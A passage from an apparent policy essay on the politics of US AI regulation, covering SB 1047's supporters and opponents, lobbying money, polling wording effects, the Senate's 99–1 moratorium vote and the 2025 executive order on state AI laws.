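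Amodei still objected that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and he worried about the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. That power would have made the ban on dangerous releases enforceable in advance, so even the large developer friendliest to the bill was uneasy about its strictest part. But Anthropic's July proposal would have let the state act against an imminent, catastrophic risk. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept intervention against visible danger, which is the case the pessimist's argument is about.

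Elon Musk also supported SB 1047, although it could have applied to his own company, xAI. He called the decision "a tough call" (KQED) but wrote that California should "probably" pass the bill (iSideWith). He said he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years.

### Members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills but felt obliged to this time (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that methods for measuring AI risk were still at an early stage, and that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting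 demonstrable harms such as misinformation and fake sexual images.

After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that the bill should still not pass, although they liked its whistleblower protection and new publication duties. They wanted the government to control the physical materials needed to make weapons, which is sensible but would not prevent a cyberattack or stop a model acting on its own. They also pointed out that anyone in California could download a model published in another state. This limits what one state can do, but it would have mattered less for SB 1047 than for most state laws because so many leading developers are based in California.

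Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported a suspicion that she was trying to hurt Wiener, who might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections.

These interventions gave Newsom political cover. If only technology companies had opposed the bill, a veto would have made him look beholden to them. But Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and eight other Democrats in Congress had also opposed it.

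### What the companies spent on lobbying

California requires companies to disclose what they pay for lobbying, but the filings do not show how much went to each bill. OpenAI first lobbied the state in 2024 and spent nearly $140,000 that year, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Companies and organizations together spent about $540 million, according to a separate CalMatters count (2025), so OpenAI's share was less than 0.03%.

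Google spent much more, $10.7 million from July to September 2024, when the legislature and Newsom were deciding on SB 1047. But LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) reports that $9.75 million of this went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology platforms pay for news. Google spent the other $950,000 or so on everything else, and it reported lobbying on more than 30 bills. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the same three months. Wiener said that Google's effort against SB 1047 inside the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online.

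The filings leave out a good deal, including the value of a founder's social media posts or of a call from a donor such as Ron Conway. Anthropic reported no state lobbying expenses until 2025, yet few organizations had more visible influence on SB 1047. It asked for specific changes in a July letter, and Wiener made many of them in August. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, names Anthropic among those he was responding to. These changes are better evidence of influence than any sum in the filings.

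Payments to politicians are also hard to interpret. On 13 September 2024, two weeks after the legislature had finished voting, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. In 2025 Meta made 34 payments to nonprofit groups, totaling about $1.2 million, at the request of California officials including Newsom. His spokesman said such payments did not influence the governor. Google made a similar $10,000 payment at the request of Wiener, who was then working on SB 53. That payment did not stop Wiener from pursuing the bill, so Meta's payments alone do not prove that Newsom could be bought.

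### Whether the opposition caused the veto

Lovely (2024), in *Californians want controls on AI*, asks why Newsom would reject a popular bill and first points to the AI industry's fierce resistance. The veto did follow that resistance, but this is weak evidence that the resistance caused it, because companies oppose most bills that would regulate them, including many that are signed.

Industry lobbying against technology bills has had mixed results. California's 2018 privacy law passed despite opposition from technology companies. Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, faced intense lobbying against a bill to protect children on social media, which also became law. Google had much more success against bills to fund journalism. One would have raised $500 million a year from large platforms, by its author's estimate, but Google instead agreed to a deal that included $55 million over five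 years for newsrooms. These examples come from people with a point to make, so they can't be used to estimate how often lobbying succeeds.

The main alternative explanation to capture is that officials agreed with the industry. Lofgren and Eshoo had worked on AI legislation for years and had defended California's privacy laws in Congress against industry opposition. They argued, among other things, that SB 1047 might entrench the largest AI companies, which is an unlikely argument to make on Google's behalf. However, venture capitalists with stakes in smaller companies were making the same argument, and Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff regularly consulted companies and venture capital firms, along with academics and civil society groups.

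Officials and companies also cited each other. OpenAI quoted Lofgren in its letter and mentioned Pelosi. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna when it asked Newsom for a veto. A month after the eight members of Congress contrasted hypothetical risks with demonstrable ones, Newsom was using the same contrast in public. By September many people were giving him the same arguments, so each additional person added less new information than it seemed.

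The strength of the pessimist's case depends partly on which explanation is right. If Newsom gave in to pressure from donors, voters' anger after a disaster could outweigh that pressure. If he and Lofgren sincerely thought the danger was speculative, better evidence could persuade them. If he was protecting an industry the state depends on, neither public anger nor better evidence would necessarily be enough.

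The evidence does not clearly separate the effects of lobbying, investor opposition and campaign money. Reported lobbying on SB 1047 was probably too small to explain the veto by itself. Broader industry opposition very likely contributed, since Newsom said he feared the bill's effect on the companies. A governor can have that fear without money having influenced him, but his sense of how much harm a bill would do comes mostly from the companies.

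### Campaign money after the veto

Spending rose sharply after 2024. Large AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics in 2025, about as much as the oil and gas industry, according to CalMatters. Meta alone put $20 million into a committee to support candidates who favored fewer AI rules. In Washington, lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

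Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that companies also lobbied against the less strict SB 53, even after Wiener had dropped liability, which had been among their main complaints about SB 1047. They adjusted their objections to fit the new text. This suggests that some of them would have opposed almost any version of SB 1047, though not all of them, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

In New York, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the RAISE Act and other AI bills in 2025. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and over $100,000 of online advertising. Some of the advertisements gave voters a form letter to send to Governor Hochul. She later had the ban on unsafe releases removed, which the bill's opponents would have wanted, but she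 may simply have wanted New York's rules to match California's.

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, then ran for Congress in Manhattan. By mid-June 2026, a super PAC called Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

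Groups that Anthropic partly funds spent more than $10 million supporting Bores before the Democratic primary on 23 June, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. With so much money on each side, no result could show what either side's spending had achieved or how much voters cared about AI.

The larger worry is that campaign spending will deter politicians it doesn't target. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators see how much money an industry has for campaigns and wonder whether it will be spent against them. Bores gave a similar warning about his own race. If they are right, the effect would mainly be that some bills are never introduced. The threat of such spending did not stop the Illinois House from unanimously approving an audit law less than a month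 before the New York primary.

The split between the companies protects some kinds of regulation better than others. A legislator who proposes audits or requires companies to publish information can now hope that one part of the industry will spend money to counter attacks from another. There might be less industry support for a bill that lets officials stop releases before any harm occurs, because Anthropic objected to much milder powers in 2024 and its own models could be blocked.

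## The split among AI scientists and what voters told pollsters

Most voters favored SB 1047 when pollsters described both sides of the debate, but the best-known AI scientists were divided, so the pessimist is only partly right to count both groups among the bill's supporters. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the technique behind current AI models. Bengio and Hinton backed the bill, while Fortune (2024) listed LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among its critics.

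### The scientists' arguments

On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The other signatories were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor. The four stressed that the bill would not require developers to get a license or official permission to release a model, or make them liable for a catastrophe even if they had taken proper care (strict liability).

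A month later, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Signers included Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta had criticized the bill, so their current employees who signed publicly contradicted their employers, which takes more courage than signing as a professor. But the signers were a small, self-selected share of the companies' staff, and some had already left.

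The most prominent opponents besides LeCun were Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later put on his expert group, and Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain. Li predicted in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…* (2024) that the bill would hurt startups, universities and open-source developers. Ng called the bill "a grave mistake" in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). Both favored some regulation of AI, and Ng praised a Senate bill against fake sexual images.

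They disagreed most with the bill's supporters about how likely a catastrophe is. The four professors called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests, and thought some could emerge within years. Ng dismissed such talk as "irresponsible fear-mongering" about hypothetical harms and argued that good uses of AI vastly outnumber bad ones. Even if they do, one engineered pandemic could outweigh a very large number of helpful chatbots. The professors also made a weak argument when they wrote that companies should not mind being held accountable for the risks if those risks were really science fiction. A company has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers whether or not the danger is real.

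Ng mainly argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that no customer will build a bomb. The best reply is the one Anthropic gave about laptops, since a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests but nobody can train a motor to do so. Bengio preferred to compare AI to medicines, aircraft and food. These comparisons are also flawed, because regulators approve a medicine for particular uses, which is closer to what Ng wanted.

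The final bill required reasonable care from developers, not a guarantee. It dropped an earlier version's "hazardous capability" test, which Ng had attacked in *Blenders Versus Bombs* as practically impossible for a developer to satisfy. Ng granted in TIME that amendments had made the bill "less bad", but he still argued as if developers would be held responsible for every misuse.

Li's more serious mistake concerned open-source models. She wrote that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could shut down. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Bengio (2024) made the same point in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety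 bill* attributes the wider quarrel partly to such errors and partly to real differences in philosophy.

Li's argument about universities was stronger. Academics can rarely afford to train a frontier model, so they study the ones that companies publish, and their research would have suffered if the bill had led companies to publish fewer. Ng added that outside researchers use open models to find flaws and propose fixes, so a law that discouraged publication could make AI less safe. Bengio conceded that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. His strongest reply was that nobody can take back a published model. People were already using one open model to generate child pornography on a massive scale, against its developer's terms, and no one could do anything about the copies.

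Li also worried that the bill would cover universities if governments gave them far more computing power. But a university that spent over $100 million on a single model would be working at the scale of a large company, and its model would probably be no less dangerous.

The two sides also differed over safety tests. The employees thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Li objected that no developer can predict every use of a model. She was right, and testing has a related limit. A test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, because a better prompt or further training may bring it out. That is a reason to treat a good result cautiously, but not to skip the test. Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' assessments of their own risks, but then wrote that society cannot let corporations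 "grade their own homework". The final bill's yearly outside audit would have partly addressed that complaint.

### Interests, and whether anyone changed sides

Several of the scientists had a financial or professional stake in the outcome. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Brice. Jacobin notes that the startup's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents. Fortune published Li's article without mentioning either fact. TIME did list Ng's businesses, which included an AI investment fund and the education company Coursera. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill.

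Supporters of the bill had ties too. Dan Hendrycks advised xAI while running the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored it. Fortune reports that the center received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, a movement very concerned about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Fortune also disclosed that Senator Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article.

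These interests matter less when anyone can check the claim. Li's description of the shutdown requirement was wrong regardless of her investments, and Bengio's was right even though the bill's author had helped him publish it. Nobody could check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the same way, so readers had more reason to consider the interests of the person making it.

No leading scientist on either side seems to have publicly reversed their view of SB 1047. Ng began his newsletter after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!" *The Merits of SB 813*, by Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, again including Russell and Lessig, endorsed a different California bill as the best-designed model yet.

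Li came closest to changing her position. The expert group she helped lead found in its June 2025 report, quoted in a release on the California State Senate website, that evidence had grown since March that models could help novices with weapons and that developers could lose control of their models. The finding fits the four professors' August 2024 prediction that dropping the bill's basic measures would look like a worse mistake within a year. But Li's main objections concerned liability and open-source development, and the new evidence did not resolve those.

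The law professor Kevin Frazier said on Lawfare's podcast that SB 1047 had become "a litmus test" of which camp someone belonged to. If so, changing sides would have been harder for a scientist than admitting a mistake about one bill.

### How politicians used the disagreement

Research on environmental policy suggests that visible disagreement among scientists weakens support for regulation. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in a survey experiment that even a small skeptical minority had this effect (*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, 2014). *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how tobacco companies, and later opponents of climate policy, promoted dissenting scientists to delay regulation.

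The comparison between smoking and AI is imperfect. Scientists who denied that smoking causes cancer were arguing against a mass of data. In 2024 there was little data about AI catastrophes and eminent people disagreed about the risk, so a politician who hesitated over SB 1047 was not ignoring a scientific consensus.

Because AI scientists were split, politicians on both sides could cite famous ones. Jacobin reports that the eight members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi all cited Li's article, and that Pelosi described her as "viewed as California's top AI academic". Wiener's office replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Lofgren and Eshoo also cited a statistical paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that apparent sudden jumps in models' abilities come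 from the way researchers score them. The citations are therefore little help in judging whether science had changed anyone's mind.

The disagreement among scientists probably made a veto easier for Newsom. Either decision would have gone against some distinguished scientists, so a veto hurt his credibility less than it would have if they had all supported the bill. A governor who would act on a clear warning might still have vetoed SB 1047 when scientists were divided, which is another reason to treat the veto as weak evidence that governments will not act.

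The dispute over this bill also made experts look more divided about regulation than they were. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, reports broad support for AI regulation among experts and majority support among the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how registered voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios of large-scale harm. Voters thought the scenarios significantly more likely than experts did, though the two groups ranked the risks similarly.

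### How wording moved the SB 1047 polls

Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 78% in polls taken within four months of each other, mainly because pollsters told people different things about the bill.

The highest figures came from a description that included no objections. In David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% of respondents were in favor. They read that companies developing the most powerful AI systems would have to "test for safety risks before releasing them". If tests showed that a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", for example through financial disruption, a power cut or biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". A company that failed to test or add safeguards could be "held accountable by the Attorney General". According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned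 the poll. The bill's sponsors were still quoting the 77% figure on the day of the veto.

Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, reused the description almost word for word in a national YouGov poll. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78% in favor, with an introduction explaining that California's legislature had passed the bill and that it could affect the whole country.

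The lowest support for the bill came from a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted just before the Assembly's vote. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reports that respondents first read an estimate that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California in five years, a very large number for a state with about 18 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would set up a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that the law might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. After reading these statements, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

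The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came from the bill. The possible size of the fines was about right, but a small startup would not have spent enough on training a model to meet the bill's threshold. The Frontier Model Division, the agency then proposed in the bill, would not have decided how models could be developed.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for regulation, gave respondents arguments from both sides. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described safety tests and liability for developers who "did not take appropriate precautions". It mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, then the opponents' view that the bill would create "needless" red tape, harm innovation and hurt small and open-source developers most. In July, 59% supported the bill. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* found 65% support in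 early August.

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, helped write the September question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The question listed the bill's provisions as safety protocols, audits, certification, a state board and civil lawsuits by the attorney general. It included the opponents' argument that harming open-source AI could centralize power in the industry and hinder safety research. The supporters' argument was again about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

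| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for a co-sponsor | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Favorable | 77% | Not published |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Main question not published in the release | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt), promoted by the Chamber | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Hostile | 28% | 46% |
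| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | Favorable | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The margins of error were between 3 and about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a 50-point gap. The two favorable polls differed by one point, although one sampled California and the other the whole country, which also suggests that the wording mattered more than who was polled. About 60% is the most believable figure for support among people who had heard both sides, because Ball had a strong reason to make the September question fair to opponents.

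The Chamber's poll is still useful as a test of how voters might respond to a hostile advertising campaign. Respondents had just read only criticism of the bill, some of it false, and even then opponents fell short of a majority. But the poll also showed that many people held their opinions weakly, because a few sentences were enough to put opponents well ahead of supporters.

Opposing arguments seem to have affected Republicans most. Republican support for the bill was 73% in the Binder poll and 44% in AIPI's July poll, while Democratic support was 82% and 71%. The claim that SB 1047 had overwhelming bipartisan support therefore depended on a favorable description of the bill, which may help explain why only two Republicans in the Assembly voted for it.

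Support also shrank when people learned who was on each side. In the poll that Ball helped write, the bill led by 37 points on the first question and by 26 after further arguments. When the pollsters listed prominent supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and Musk, and opponents such as Pelosi, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, a 15-point lead. The arguments changed along with the names, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the names, but the drop is what one would expect from research on scientific dissent.

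Leaving out a "not sure" option can also inflate support. YouGov let respondents say only that Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, and 80% said he should sign. AIPI's July poll included "not sure", which 34% chose, while 52% wanted him to sign and 14% wanted a veto.

Polls differed just as much on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal government was best placed to do it and 25% preferred the states. AIPI asked in September whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 47% said yes, against 34% who wanted only federal rules. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from a 2025 campaign against the proposed moratorium on US state AI laws, offered a third choice, regulation by both levels of government, and 73% chose it. Many voters probably had no firm view about which level of government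 should regulate AI and just wanted someone to make rules.

### How much AI counts when people vote

In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 47% of Californians said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for the legislator, and 16% said less likely. These figures probably overstate the bill's importance to voters, because respondents had just spent several minutes answering questions about it. AIPI acknowledged that AI was a less important political issue than others, though it had a strong incentive to claim otherwise.

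By autumn 2026, after a series of AI incidents, pollsters with no stake in a particular AI bill were finding strong support for regulation. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. A week later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter "guardrails". Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new rules and thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

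Yet AI was not among the leading issues in the November midterm elections. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's poll (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). The economy also led in the Pew Research Center's survey (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

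These results are compatible, since someone can prefer a candidate who would regulate AI and still vote for the other one because of food prices. The Quinnipiac result suggests that politicians can safely support guardrails, while the issue rankings suggest that they may not lose many votes by opposing them. This could change if AI affected people's lives more directly. EconoTimes mentions another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community.

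Rasmussen also found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. That gives them a reason to campaign on it, but Republican voters may turn against regulation if they come to see it as a Democratic cause.

The polls make it unlikely that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because the public was against it. They cannot show whether he gave in to the industry or agreed with it, since public opinion would be the same in either case. They also don't show how voters would react to a government stopping a model. The Binder, Chamber and Ball polls all left out the bill's strictest provision, its ban on dangerous releases. An AIPI poll in August 2024 came closer, finding that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% wanted companies to be liable only afterward. But most voters would not notice the effects of enforcing standards on a company, whereas shutting down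 a model might take away something they use every day.

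## The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, while New York's legislators were considering the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to stop US states from enforcing AI laws. The Senate ended the attempt on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Most of the senators were voting on a question that had already been settled, which weakens the margin as evidence that governments will restrain AI, though people who expect them to can cite it much as pessimists cite the veto of SB 1047.

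### The ten-year ban in the budget bill

The moratorium was a short passage in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, without a separate floor vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, said in June that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill, so the House result is poor evidence that most members wanted the moratorium.

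Republicans had 53 senators, seven short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, so they used budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate on tax and spending bills so that a simple majority can pass them. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from these bills if they are mainly about policy and only incidentally about the budget. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule.

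Because a plain ban on state laws has little effect on the federal budget, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of a grant. Under the text his committee released on 5 June, states that regulated AI models could lose their share of $500 million in new AI infrastructure funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The parliamentarian accepted the condition after the committee specified that it would not cover all of the $42 billion Congress had set aside for broadband in 2021.

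The Senate version was much weaker than the House's, because a state could keep its AI laws by refusing the money. Divided equally, the $500 million would have been $10 million per state, which California could easily have given up. A poorer state with few AI laws might have taken it.

### The compromise and its collapse

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared that the moratorium would undermine laws protecting children and recording artists. Her state had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of singers' voices. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt "generally applicable" laws, such as those on children's safety online, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

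The exemption covered these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI warned that this phrase would lead to lawsuits and might leave the laws Blackburn wanted to save unprotected. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favored the moratorium, told Reason that the exemption would have made those laws safer.

On either reading, the compromise would not have protected a law like SB 1047. A statute written specifically for frontier models is not generally applicable, so a state that enforced one would have risked its share of the money. For about a day, Blackburn was willing to accept that in return for protections for children and artists.

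Blackburn withdrew late on Monday 30 June, saying that the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama", 27 hours of almost continuous voting on amendments. She joined two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to delete the moratorium. The Senate voted on the proposal at about 4:30 in the morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the moratorium. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

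### The reasons opponents gave

Inside Privacy reports that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, which seldom campaign together, also opposed it.

The Markup reports that Republicans who opposed the moratorium worried about deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people), job losses, and states' rights. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky called the moratorium federal overreach that would prevent states from experimenting. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas celebrated the vote, saying "This is how you take on big tech!" Cruz countered that without the moratorium, states would strangle AI with "EU-style regulation".

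In these three outlets' reports, no senator or governor gives a reason that concerns catastrophic risk. Greene, a member of the House, came closest. In June she warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, and after the vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

The moratorium's opponents were silent on this because they were mostly defending laws that already existed, and on 1 July 2025 no state had a frontier AI law in force. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul had not yet signed it, and SB 53 was still going through California's legislature. The state AI laws listed on the Senate Commerce Committee's website include a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, a Utah law requiring that consumers be told when they are dealing with AI, and bans on software that landlords use to set rents. Even among the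 state AI laws enacted in 2025, most dealt with a specific harm and only 26 placed broad duties on private companies, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025).

A senator who said nothing about catastrophe in 2025 may still have cared about it, but the vote is not evidence that many did. Officials' priorities had changed by September 2026, when 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for comprehensive rules on AI development itself (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

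### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Cruz wrote the Senate version of the moratorium and spent weeks defending it, but he voted to delete it. *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025) notes that Cruz and Blackburn ended up on the same side. Cruz evidently saw no point in voting for the moratorium once he had lost, though he had not changed his mind about state AI laws.

The Senate needed only 51 votes to delete the moratorium. All 47 Democrats and allied independents opposed it, and so did the Republicans Blackburn, Collins, Paul and Josh Hawley of Missouri. The Senate would therefore have deleted it even if the other 49 Republicans had voted to keep it.

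Once those 49 senators could see that the moratorium was lost, voting for it would have gained them nothing, and a future opponent could have run an advertisement accusing them of siding with technology companies against children. The roll call is therefore consistent with anywhere from 51 to 99 convinced opponents. Tillis did not face the same electoral risk, because he had announced two days earlier that he would not run again.

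The senators who voted to remove the moratorium also wanted very different things. Paul generally distrusts regulation and objected to the federal government taking the decision away from the states. A senator who preferred a shorter moratorium or a single federal law could also have voted to remove this moratorium. So could a senator who wanted no AI regulation at any level but believed the Constitution leaves such matters to the states.

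Still, the vote was a serious defeat for the moratorium's supporters. Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, had backed the measure, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters could not keep enough Republican votes even for a version that let states avoid the moratorium by giving up a grant.

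### The defense bill and the executive order

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that had written the original moratorium, promised to keep trying. The next opportunity was the defense authorization bill, which attracts proposals that might fail by themselves because Congress passes it every year. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the bill, and Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill was not the right place for preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it.

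This second attempt had no roll call, but in one respect it is better evidence than the first. In December, supporters still had something to win, the president openly supported them, and they had had five months to find votes. They gave up because they apparently could not find enough, and nobody had an incentive to pretend otherwise.

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave several agencies deadlines:

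- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, within 90 days of that list.
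- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The president's threat to broadband money revived an idea that the Senate had rejected in July, and this time Congress did not vote on it. The threat is legally weaker coming from a president, who generally cannot add conditions to money that Congress has already granted unless the statute permits it.

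In the order, Trump also asked two of his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exemptions for laws on child safety, data centers, and state governments' own purchases and use of AI. The exemptions apply only to that proposal, so the task force could still challenge a state child-safety law. Both the order and the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz made exemptions where opposition had been loudest, and neither exempted frontier AI safety.

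Transparency laws were also exposed, because the Commerce Department's list had to include any law that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A critic could try to argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this, since both require companies to publish how they manage risk. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the most exposed state because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other.

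### What the litigation task force has done

The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026 and was the only agency to meet its deadline, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF 2026). Andy Jung, who wrote it, works for TechFreedom, which had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. In late June, the Commerce Department still had not published its list, and the delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed its policy statement, which warned companies not to "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state laws (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*).

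On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI used in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

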